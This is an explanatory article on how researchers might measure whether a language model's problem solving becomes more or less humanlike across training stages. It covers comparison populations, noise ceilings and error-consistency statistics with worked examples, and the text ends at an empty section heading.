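# Measuring how humanlike a model's problem solving is across training

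## What is being measured, and at which points in training?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it first on a very large body of text, mostly written by people, and then with other methods that make it more useful and better at hard problems. These later stages may make its problem solving less humanlike. Researchers can check this with several measures of how humanlike the problem solving is, but the measures may disagree.

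Adults can get 85 from 47 + 38 in different ways. One might add in columns, getting 15 from the units, writing 5, carrying 1 and getting 8 tens. Another might add 50 and 38, then subtract 3. In *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, a study of how adults do such sums, the column method was by far the most common. Participants used it on 74% of problems without a carry and about 50% of those with one. On problems with a carry, more participants rounded or split up the units.

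A language model also writes 85 for 47 + 38. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that each represented a number as a position on a kind of helix, a curve that winds around as the number grows. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, much like moving a clock hand forward. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a similar mechanism, using 6 + 8 as an example. The model finds the remainders of the sum after division by 2, 5 and 10 in parallel, and gets 0, 4 and 4. For 47 + 38, the same remainders are 1, 0 and 5. These remainders determine only the last digit, so the model needs something with a longer period to find the tens.

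The answer 85 doesn't show which of these methods produced it, but other sums are more informative. A model that writes its answer from left to right must write the leading digit before it has worked out any carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, trace models' trouble with addition to a shortcut in which the model looks only one digit ahead to predict the carry. One digit is enough for 47 + 38 but not for 147 + 255, because the tens add up to 9 and the carry into the hundreds depends on the units. The shortcut works fairly well for two numbers and fails for several. People's difficulties have a different source. Neth and Payne (2025), in *Decade effects in mental addition*, found that adults added lists of numbers more easily when the lists allowed round intermediate sums. Given some choice about the order, the participants arranged their additions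 to produce these round sums. A person and a model could therefore agree on every short sum and still differ in which long ones they get wrong, which are harder for them, and how they reach the answers they get right.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, which produces a base model. The model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, a forum thread or a piece of code, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives more probability to the text that actually followed. For each token, or piece of text, the procedure minimises −log p(next token | text so far). Good prediction requires more than fluency. For example, a model needs some grasp of multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and some grasp of the people involved to continue a quarrel on a forum. Human text also contains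 mistakes, so good prediction includes predicting the slips that students often make.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective, but the model now imitates example answers that its developers have chosen. Those answers need not come from people. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reasoning model whose training began with thousands of examples of conversational, humanlike thinking. A later round of fine-tuning used machine-written examples selected by rejection sampling, in which developers draw many outputs from a model and keep the good ones.

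The remaining stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, the score usually comes from a second model that developers have trained on comparisons between pairs of answers. The reward depends on which answers are preferred, and a preferred answer need not resemble anything a person would have written. The comparisons can also involve little human judgment. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers built 66,000 preference pairs by having an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge the answers. They scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it.

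Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers dispenses with preferences. A rule compares the final answer with the known one, or a compiler runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek-AI's procedure drew 16 outputs for each question and gave output *i* the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of everything in the right outputs, including the reasoning, and lowers the probability of everything in the wrong ones. Applied directly to a base model, without fine-tuning first, this procedure raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also rewarded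 correct formatting, weighted equally with accuracy, but did not score the content of the reasoning.

The order given here is simplified. DeepSeek-R1's training used automatic checks before preference scores, which were added only in the last 400 steps of the final stage. It also included a second round of fine-tuning between the two rounds of reinforcement learning. "After reinforcement learning" can therefore mean quite different things for different models.

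Why does only imitation hold a model to given text? Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a formal answer. Write x for the question, z for the reasoning trace (the text a model writes before its final answer) and y for the answer. Imitation minimises the expected value of −ln π(z, y | x), where π is the model's probability, so every word of the trace counts. Reward for correct answers maximises the expected value of π(y | x), which equals

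Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z).

The sum runs over all possible traces, and every trace that leads to the right answer is equally good, however odd it looks. Sullivan and Koller define a model's distance from human language as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that this distance has a finite upper limit in any fine-tuning run whose loss never rises, but no upper limit in a reward run whose expected reward never falls.

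These theorems only describe what training permits, so a model trained on reward may still stay close to its starting point. The limit on imitation may also be loose if the examples are far from ordinary human language. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. DeepSeek-AI used a small penalty and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, which would slow the model's drift without keeping it close to its base.

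### Selection or departure

There are two rival expectations about what reward does in practice. The first is that it selects among humanlike ways of behaving that the model learned in pretraining. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (February 2026) argues for this at length. In this account, a base model has learned to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and so contains something like a probability distribution over them. Each later training example acts as evidence, so training on answer y to question x gives more weight to characters who would have answered y and less to those who would not. This narrows the distribution around one character, a knowledgeable and helpful "Assistant". The model can still learn new skills, such as the syntax for calling a software tool, but these become skills of the same humanlike character.

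Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. This is hard to explain unless the training shifted the model towards a nineteenth-century writer, because learning only the bird names would not change unrelated answers. In the online discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter objected that most of the examples would have looked like support whatever the results, and that predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence. The commenter conceded that the bird-name result was difficult to explain away.

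The selection view, though, implies less about problem solving than it first seems to. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Anthropic interprets such errors as a humanlike character imperfectly portrayed, whose intention is intact but whose execution is limited by what the underlying model can do. This may well be right, but it means that strange errors are not evidence against the selection view, so a measure based on errors cannot refute it by itself.

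The second expectation is that strong pressure for reward produces methods that no person uses. DeepSeek-AI skipped fine-tuning in its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, partly because it suspected that human patterns would limit exploration and shut out "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". It is unclear whether training produced such pathways. The model's traces grew very long and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, though Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people mix languages too. The traces also contained checks of earlier steps, attempts at alternatives and a sudden rise in the word "wait", all of which resemble a student's rough work. None of these observations comes from comparing the model with people working on the same problems.

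Game programs provide a better argument for departure. Networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman play at chess and Go through reinforcement learning without seeing any human games, so training cannot have selected their methods from a human repertoire. Anthropic cites this case against its own view and accepts that much heavier post-training (everything after the base model) could weaken that view, although it noticed no weakening during 2025. Another commenter on *The persona selection model*, drawing on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, combined the two expectations, predicting that scaled-up reinforcement learning will keep the existing character but distort it, eventually beyond recognition.

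Perhaps weak reward mostly selects among the base model's existing behaviors and strong reward departs from them, in which case it would be useful to know where the change happens. Sullivan and Koller hypothesize more specifically that departure happens when the base model can't already do the task. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, once by imitation and once by reward. The Qwen base model finished on the right answer 20% of the time, and in another 41% of cases it gave the right answer first and then ran on into new questions, so much of what it had to learn from reward was to stop. Its traces were about as easy to follow after reward training as after imitation training. The Llama and Gemma base models solved fewer than one problem in ten, and their traces were harder to follow after reward training than after imitation training. This fits the hypothesis, but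 the study used one dataset and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the readers who tried to follow the traces were other language models.

Researchers disagree about whether training with reward can add anything new to a model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) finds that the trained model's reasoning paths are already present in its base model, while *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite.

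### Drift as a curve

To test either expectation, fix a measure m and a group of people P who have done the tasks. Then take the checkpoints of one training run, the saved copies c_0, c_1, …, c_T of its weights, and score each of them. Call the score H(c_t; m, P), with higher values meaning closer to the people. Drift from checkpoint s to a later checkpoint t is a fall in that score:

H(c_s; m, P) − H(c_t; m, P) > 0.

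If the measure or the people change between s and t, the difference means nothing.

The shape of the whole curve matters more than its two ends. Humanlikeness might rise during pretraining, as the model learns to do the tasks at all, and fall later. Selection would suggest a shift early in post-training that levels off once the Assistant has settled. Departure would suggest a fall that continues for as long as the reward training does and is steepest on problems the base model could not solve. A fall alone does little to distinguish the two, since a selected character who reasons like an expert would also move away from the average participant, so the choice of P matters a great deal.

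Most existing evidence covers too few points in training to form a curve. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base models with their post-trained versions on a fixed collection of psychology experiments. The post-trained versions were consistently worse at predicting what participants did. This is strong evidence about the start and end of post-training, but it doesn't show how the models changed in between. They also found that the gap widened from one generation of Qwen models to the next, but the generations are separate training runs, so the widening isn't drift in the sense used here.

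The score can come from several kinds of measure. Error consistency measures how much two solvers agree on which items they get right and wrong, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. Difficulty correlation compares how hard each item is for people and for a model. Strategy classification sorts solutions by method, as with columns and rounding above. Intelligibility tests check whether people can follow a model's reasoning trace. Reading-time studies relate the probability a model assigns to each word to how long readers spend on it, and a brain-alignment score measures how well a model's internal activations predict recorded brain activity for the same stimuli. Psychology experiments usually use negative log-likelihood, which is lower (better) when the model assigns higher probability to what participants did. Chess and Go researchers use move-matching accuracy, the share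 of positions in which a program's first choice is the move a human played.

### Capability, values and manner

A high score on any of these does not mean the model is better. If most people make a particular mistake on a reasoning problem, a model that never makes it is more capable than they are but less humanlike. Sullivan and Koller prove more generally that loosening any limit on a model's distance from human language allows a higher expected reward. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because some drift comes with competence. The model with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the most likely answer, and being surer of that answer than people are already counts as distance.

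Researchers can compare how people and models solve problems while holding competence roughly level. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) did this in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, using 270 puzzles that people and models can both solve reliably, each with 3 to 8 valid solutions. The models' choices among those solutions resembled one another far more than they resembled people's, and they were less varied in every family of puzzle.

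These measures also don't assess whether a model has good values. Binz and colleagues distinguish the behavioural similarity they study from "alignment" in the safety sense, which means compliance with human preferences and values. A model that predicted people perfectly would also have to predict them cheating and losing their tempers.

Sounding human is a separate property, and developers can train for it directly. *HAL* (2026) describes models trained to score higher on a measure of humanlike conversation. Their scores rose over successive passes through the training data in several model families and sizes, with no clear relation between a model's size and its gain. On several conversational traits, the models' scores varied less as training went on.

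## Which humans, and similar in what respect?

Whether a model seems to become more or less humanlike during training can depend on which people it is compared with. Suppose a model makes beginners' slips in algebra before post-training and the rarer mistakes of a mathematician afterward. On the same measure and the same outputs, its score against first-year students falls and its score against mathematicians rises, and both results are correct. Chess researchers deal with this by building separate models for different skill levels, though human play has also changed since strong programs appeared.

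The conditions people work under also affect the comparison. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a cat until several image-recognition programs, viewing it through a simulated retina, labelled it a dog. People given only a brief look at the altered picture also called it a dog, so hurried people may look more like the programs than unhurried people do. Tools also affect how people perform. Someone who adds 147 and 255 on paper writes the carry down and is less likely to lose it than someone working in their head. A model that writes a reasoning trace is arguably closer to the person with paper, and comparing it with mental arithmetic would confuse a difference in tools with a difference in method. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people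 also get tired over a long session, which programs don't.

Some comparisons use an answer key instead of data from people. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine well-known AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and social situations. On average, participants agreed with the official answer on 69.7% of trials. On a benchmark about supportive language they agreed on 45%, where guessing would give 50%. A model with a perfect score would therefore answer quite differently from the participants. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a related bias, scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from "human-like" performance,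 which includes matching their errors and uncertainty.

### Cultural skew

Psychologists have drawn most of their participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. These people are unusual by world standards in their values and some habits of thought. The text that language models learn from has a similar skew, because people elsewhere are less likely to be online and English dominates the internet.

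In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 adults in 65 nations, using questions from the World Values Survey. They sampled 1,000 GPT responses to each question, then correlated GPT's answers with each nation's average answers across all the questions. The correlation tended to be weaker for nations more culturally distant from the United States (r = −0.70 across the 49 nations with distance data). When they grouped the nations by similarity, GPT fell closest to the United States and Uruguay and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

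A model can be closest to Americans and still not be much like them. When Atari and colleagues reduced the answers to a smaller number of underlying dimensions, GPT was an outlier from every nation on two of them.

Attitudes also differ from problem solving, but one of their other tests is closer to it. In the triad task, participants decide which two of three things belong together, for example shampoo, hair and beard. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while hair and shampoo are related by use. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair by category, and people elsewhere more often pair by relationship. Among 31 human populations, GPT's answers were closest to those from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Neither pairing is wrong, so a test of accuracy would not detect this difference.

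This evidence dates from 2023, and the effect sizes may not hold for current models. Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause, but they did not compare a base model with its post-trained version. They also point out that the people who give feedback in post-training belong to particular cultures, and that training a model to avoid offensive output could make it less like people in general, who do produce such output. Post-training could therefore move a model from one population's habits towards another's, and a study with participants from a single country would record this as the model becoming more or less humanlike. If the participants and the training text come from the same few countries, the score will overstate how closely the model resembles people elsewhere.

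### The average person and actual people

Even when a model is compared with the right population, it can match the average answer without matching any person's answer. In 2015 a photograph of a dress circulated widely because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold. Ying and colleagues note that pooling these judgments makes viewers look very uncertain about the colors, although each viewer was quite sure. They found the same pattern on some of their questions about irony and fantasy, where answers clustered at both ends of the scale and participants reported high confidence.

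The triad task gives a simple numerical case. Imagine a group in which half the people always pair by category and half always pair by relationship, and a model that picks either pairing with probability 1/2 each time. On every triad the model reproduces the group's proportions exactly. Over ten triads, though, each person gives ten answers of the same kind, and the model does so with probability

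2 × (1/2)^10 = 1/512.

To detect this, researchers have to keep each person's answers together and check whether the answers from any single run of the model resemble any one person's.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, did this with a game about brewing potions. The player repeatedly chose one of six potions to attempt, then picked two or four ingredients in order and learned whether the recipe was right. After 144 free choices, the player took a surprise test on all the recipes. The human data came from 175 people, and the models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model fine-tuned on the results of psychology experiments. Each model played a text version 50 times.

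The study recorded features of each player's behavior, such as how often the player repeated a goal. It then computed the distance from each model run to the most similar person:

d(x) = min_h √( Σ_k ((x_k − h_k) / s_k)² ).

Here x_k is the run's value on feature k, h_k is person h's value and s_k is the standard deviation among people, which puts the features on a common scale. Repeating the calculation for each person, with that person left out of the search, gives their distance from the nearest other person. For all five models, the runs were significantly farther from their nearest human than people were from theirs (p < 0.002). Telling the models to act as the original participants, who were university students, made little difference.

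Claude's results show how an average can mislead. Claude chose easy, two-ingredient potions 62% of the time, and people chose them 61% of the time. But the standard deviation was 0.47 across Claude's runs and 0.14 across people. Values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.62 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.49, so in nearly every run Claude must have chosen almost all easy potions or almost all hard ones. In every run, Claude most often chose the first potion on the list, and the order of the list varied between versions of the game. The 62% probably reflects how often an easy potion came first.

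Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to people on several individual features. It repeated its previous goal 53% of the time, compared with 54% for people, and its preference for easy potions had a similar average and spread. But people worked through possible recipes in the order the ingredients appeared about 13 times on average, while Gemini did so fewer than 4 times. Gemini also got 99% of the tested recipes right, with almost no variation, while people averaged 64% and varied widely.

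Nearest-human distance has its own weaknesses. It depends on which features the researchers record, and overlapping features count more than once. If accuracy is one of the features, a model that outperforms everyone is automatically far from every participant. The distance also shrinks for both models and people as the human sample grows, so values from samples of different sizes aren't comparable. A model whose 50 runs all copied the same participant would get a perfect score without representing the other 174, so Molinaro and colleagues also compared the full spread of scores on each feature. Both comparisons are needed, particularly across training, because a model's runs can become less varied while their average stays the same.

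### Answers, errors, methods and representations

Two solvers can be similar in their final answers, in which items they get right and wrong, in the method they use, or in how they represent the problem internally. Similarity in one of these respects doesn't guarantee similarity in the others.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, illustrate this with two ways of sorting a list. Quicksort picks one item, puts smaller items on one side of it and larger items on the other, then does the same to each side. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Both turn 3, 1, 4, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and they return the same output for every other list too, so comparing outputs can't tell them apart. Geirhos and colleagues say the two have the same decision rule, meaning the same mapping from inputs to outputs,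 but different strategies.

A program's running time, or the intermediate steps it writes down, can show whether it uses Quicksort or Mergesort. For example, a simple version of Quicksort that always picks the first item as its pivot is very slow on a long list that is already in order, and Mergesort isn't. Two programs that both run Mergesort could still store their numbers differently, one in binary and the other as decimal digits, and only looking inside them would show the difference.

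Geirhos and colleagues conclude that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. The sorting example shows why they are not sufficient. They are necessary only where the method itself produces the errors, as a model's one-digit lookahead does in long additions. Suppose two people both add in columns, know how to carry, and occasionally slip through inattention. Their slips fall on different sums, so their errors agree no more than chance would predict, even though they use the same method.

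The vision scientist David Marr proposed a more general scheme, with three levels for understanding any system that processes information. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and processes it uses, and the implementational level describes how it is physically built. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, are alike at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. People and language models plainly differ in how they are built, so the debate about human-likeness concerns the other two levels. Ying and colleagues work at what they call the behavioral level, which includes patterns of error and which they say corresponds most closely to Marr's computational level.

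One objection to the scheme is that behavior reflects all three levels at once, so a shared pattern of errors can't be assigned neatly to one of them. At the computational level, 147 plus 255 is 402, and that description doesn't predict that someone will write 392. People write 392 because they forget to carry the 1 from the units column, which depends on their method and on the limits of their memory. The levels still help in stating a claim, because "the model makes students' mistakes" and "the model adds the way students do" need different evidence.

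### Performance and competence

A difference in behavior can also be misleading. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge a system has, from performance, what it does when asked to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has misspoken. Firestone gives another example: infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer, as if surprised, when an object in a puppet show floats without support. They know something about falling objects, but their poor hand control hides it.

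Firestone argues that comparisons of people with machines should make the same allowance. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, as with the simulated retina, or put the machine's limits on people. One experiment took the second approach with image-recognition programs that had confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The programs could answer only from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from a short list of those labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. Where neither approach works, researchers can give each side a version of the task that suits it, as psychologists do when they reward children with stickers and adults with money.

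*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models, and it matters for comparing stages of training. Under a strict marking scheme, Sullivan and Koller's Qwen base model would fail whenever it kept writing after a right answer. Once training had taught the model to stop, its scores would show a large gain in mathematics, though much of the change would be in performance rather than competence.

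The distinction is testable if researchers name the suspected constraint in advance, remove it and accept whatever difference remains. Otherwise, a critic could object that it protects a favored theory from any evidence, since researchers can blame every unhumanlike failure on some constraint that nobody has yet removed. Firestone grants that the distinction's theoretical status is still debated, but he describes cases where it counted against similarity. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language, and he still failed to learn its grammar. Nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another but stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. No obvious constraint explained the failure, because people needed no special help with the task and the networks had only two answers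 to choose from.

### How much agreement is possible

People disagree with each other, and the same person may answer differently on another day, so even an ideal model would not agree perfectly with human data. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this variation. A correlation of 0.55 between a model and people is poor if the ceiling is 0.95 but excellent if it is 0.60.

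To find the ceiling for a correlation, researchers first estimate reliability, the extent to which the data would come out the same if they collected them again. A common method is split-half reliability. They divide the participants at random into two halves, work out how hard each item was for each half and correlate the two sets of difficulties. They usually repeat this over many random divisions and take the average. Each half has only half the participants and is noisier than the full sample, so they adjust the result upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula:

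reliability of the full sample = 2r / (1 + r).

If the halves correlate at 0.60, the full sample has a reliability of 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75. The same procedure works for a model that gives varying answers, with repeated runs in place of participants.

Noise in either set of data pulls the observed correlation towards zero. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(human reliability × model reliability).

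Suppose people's difficulties have a reliability of 0.75, the model's have a reliability of 0.90, and the two correlate at 0.55. The ceiling for the observed correlation is √(0.75 × 0.90), or about 0.82, so the corrected correlation is 0.55 / 0.82, or about 0.67.

The correction can reverse an apparent drift. Suppose the model above is the final checkpoint, and an earlier checkpoint correlated with people at 0.50. Judging by the raw scores, training appears to have made the model more humanlike. But if the earlier checkpoint's answers varied much more from run to run, giving a reliability of 0.60, its denominator is √(0.75 × 0.60), or about 0.67, and its corrected correlation is about 0.75. After correction, human-likeness fell from 0.75 to 0.67.

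The formula assumes that the noise in the two sets of data is unrelated, and it becomes unstable when reliability is low, sometimes giving corrected values above 1. It also treats real differences between people as noise. In the imaginary triad group, every large enough sample would show the same even split, so the group's data would be highly reliable even though they describe no one in the group.

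Researchers sometimes use agreement between two people as the standard instead, as Geirhos and colleagues do for errors. This standard is sensible, but a model can exceed it. Suppose each person's pattern of difficulty combines a shared pattern with an individual one, and any two people's patterns correlate at 0.36. A model that reproduced the shared pattern exactly would correlate with each person at √0.36 = 0.60. It would predict people better than they predict one another, even though it captured nothing particular to any of them.

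## Do models make the mistakes people make?

Two solvers who both score 80% on a test may fail the same questions or different ones. Error consistency measures how much their failures overlap. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to compare image-recognition programs with people. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check how well two raters agree. Calculating error consistency requires only a record of which items each solver got right.

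Suppose a person and a checkpoint both attempt 100 problems. The person solves 80 and the model solves 70, with this overlap:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 20 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 10 |

They are both right or both wrong on 70 problems, so the observed agreement is 0.70. This sounds high, but accurate solvers agree often by chance, since each is usually right. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, they are both right with probability pq and both wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so

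expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Here that is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the room left above it:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.21.

A κ of 0 means the two agree no more than unrelated solvers would, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. A negative κ means they tend to fail on different items.

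Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive reading. Imagine that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the items and works independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ is exactly the copied fraction. If they aren't, κ is the copied fraction multiplied by

(1 − p² − (1 − p)²) / (1 − expected),

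where p is the person's accuracy. In the example this factor is 0.32 / 0.38, or about 0.84, so a κ of 0.21 corresponds to copying a quarter of the results.

### Why rising accuracy can look like drift

κ can reach 1 only when the two accuracies are equal. In the example the person fails 20 problems and the model fails 30. At best the model fails all of the person's 20 and 10 more, which gives an observed agreement of 0.90. The largest possible κ is therefore (0.90 − 0.62) / 0.38, or about 0.74.

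Suppose later training raises the model to 95 correct answers out of 100. It fails only 5 problems, so even if the person fails all of those too, the two still disagree on the person's other 15 failures. Observed agreement can't exceed 0.85, while expected agreement has risen to 0.77. The largest possible κ is now (0.85 − 0.77) / 0.23, or about 0.35. A checkpoint that scored 0.60 before this training would have to score lower after it, whether or not its way of solving problems had changed. A model that reaches 100% gets a κ of 0 against anyone who makes mistakes, the same score as a solver whose errors are unrelated to that person's.

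κ can also fall well before it meets this limit. In the table, the person shares 10 of the model's 30 errors, or one third. Suppose training removes 25 of the 30 without favoring either kind, so that the person still shares a third of the 5 that remain. Observed agreement is then about 0.783 and κ is about 0.06. The errors the model still makes overlap with the person's as much as they did before, yet κ has dropped from 0.21 to 0.06. Dividing each κ by its largest possible value doesn't remove the effect, because the result still falls, from 0.29 to 0.17.

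The simplest safeguard is to report the table's four counts for every checkpoint. Readers can then calculate both accuracies, κ, the largest κ possible at those accuracies, and the fraction of the model's errors that people share. If κ falls while that fraction holds steady, the model has mainly become more accurate. If both fall, there is stronger evidence that the model is making different kinds of errors.

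Klein and colleagues also recommend choosing items that people get right about half the time. Expected agreement is then 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy, and κ equals the copied fraction for every model. This makes checkpoints easier to compare, but it doesn't remove the limit. A model that is 95% accurate could copy at most 10% of a person's results on these items, since half of what it copied would be wrong. Researchers can also give the later checkpoint harder items, but then the items change along with the model.

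κ also needs a confidence interval, which earlier studies often left out. Klein and colleagues use bootstrapping. From the 100 problems they would draw 100 at random, allowing repeats, and recompute κ. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. For the table above it would run from roughly 0 to 0.4. With 1,000 problems in the same proportions it would run from about 0.15 to 0.27. They suggest at least 1,000 trials per solver and an accuracy of around 75%, and in any case no more than 90%. For two checkpoints of one model, it makes sense to redraw the same problems for both and compute an interval for the difference.

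### Results from image recognition

In the 2020 experiments, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. For these pictures, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, also scored 0.07 against people, even though it had been the leading model of the primate visual system on a benchmark based largely on brain recordings. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71, so the two networks' errors were much more like each other's than like people's.

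More accurate networks did not reliably make errors more like people's. Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 networks and compared them by their accuracy on ordinary photographs. When networks were more accurate, their errors were more humanlike on silhouettes but less humanlike on the photographs themselves. On line drawings and the mixed pictures, accuracy was unrelated to how humanlike the errors were.

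*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models, 90 people and 17 kinds of altered image. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, had the highest average κ with people, at 0.28, compared with 0.21 for ResNet-50. Noisy Student was the most accurate model, at 83%, but its κ was only 0.17, even though its observed agreement with people was the highest of all, at 0.764 compared with CLIP's 0.758. Its accuracy also raised the agreement expected by chance, and it was more accurate than people on many of the images. Its low κ may therefore partly reflect unequal accuracy, as in the worked example.

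The same study has some evidence that training data could matter far more than a network's design in shaping its errors, at least for some kinds of picture. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 have different designs, but when both were trained on the same photographs, their κ on line drawings was 0.68. Two copies of ResNet-50 had a κ of only 0.10 on line drawings when one was trained on photographs and the other on photographs repainted in the style of artworks. On silhouettes, the two pairs had nearly the same κ (0.71 and 0.67).

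Klein and colleagues reanalyzed the 2021 data with confidence intervals and still found the main result, that people agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because the intervals of neighboring models overlapped. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behavior, any of the top ten except the leader could have been second. Consecutive checkpoints of one training run probably differ even less than neighboring models do, so a small fall in κ from one checkpoint to the next would be weak evidence of drift.

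*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on distortions that were unlikely to appear even in training sets collected from the whole web. One distortion rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. In the laboratory, 19 people gave 11,400 answers. The best model averaged 67.5% correct, the best participant 55.2% and the average participant 47.0%. κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the appendix, but from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text. Li and colleagues note that the values resemble those from 2021 and conclude that models have become better at the task without becoming more humanlike.

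The conclusion is plausible, but the values are hard to interpret. Unequal accuracy lowers the maximum possible κ here too, to about 0.60 for the best model and the average participant. Only one person judged each image, so there is no κ between people to use as a noise ceiling. The calculation also appears to pool mild and severe distortions. Nearly everyone succeeds on the mild ones and fails on the severe ones, which raises κ even if people and models fail on different pictures at any given level. The 2021 study avoided this by computing κ separately at each level and then averaging.

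All of these studies compare finished models from separate training runs. They show that accuracy can rise substantially without a matching rise in errors shared with people, but they can't show when in training a model's errors start or stop resembling people's.

### The same wrong answer

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answer was given. For 147 + 255, a person who forgets a carry may write 392, while a model that looks only one digit ahead may miss the carry into the hundreds and write 302. Both answers are wrong, so κ counts them as agreement, even though they suggest different methods.

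Multiple-choice tests can separate such cases if each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. For example, the options for 1/2 + 1/3 might be 5/6, 2/5, 1/6 and 2/6. A student who adds the numerators and adds the denominators will choose 2/5. If a model also chooses 2/5, and makes the corresponding choice on other fraction questions, it probably shares the misconception or has learned to reproduce it.

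The chance of a match has to come from the options people actually choose. With three wrong options, random guessing would produce a match one time in three. But suppose that 60% of the students who get the question wrong choose 2/5, 25% choose 1/6 and 15% choose 2/6. Two of these students, picked at random, would match with probability

0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² ≈ 0.45.

A model that chose 2/5 whenever it was wrong would match a student 60% of the time. That is more often than students match one another, even though the model would never make two of their three mistakes. Comparing how often people and the model choose each wrong option is therefore better than only counting matches. Even then, a shared choice may reflect the question more than the solvers, since an option that looks right for several reasons will attract people and models who reason differently.

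Klein and colleagues mention a 2025 variant of error consistency, by Goel and colleagues, that compares the answers themselves and adjusts the chance level for each solver's accuracy. Any such measure still has fewer wrong answers to compare as accuracy rises. In the worked example, the person and the model both fail 10 problems at the earlier checkpoint and at most 5 at the later one. Researchers who can read a model's probabilities can partly make up for this by looking at how it ranks the wrong options, even on questions where its first choice is right.

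A fixed set of answer options also limits which mistakes a study can find, because the test's designers chose the possible mistakes in advance. Finding mistakes that nobody anticipated requires tasks in which solvers build their own answers.

### Rebuilding the rule behind a wrong answer

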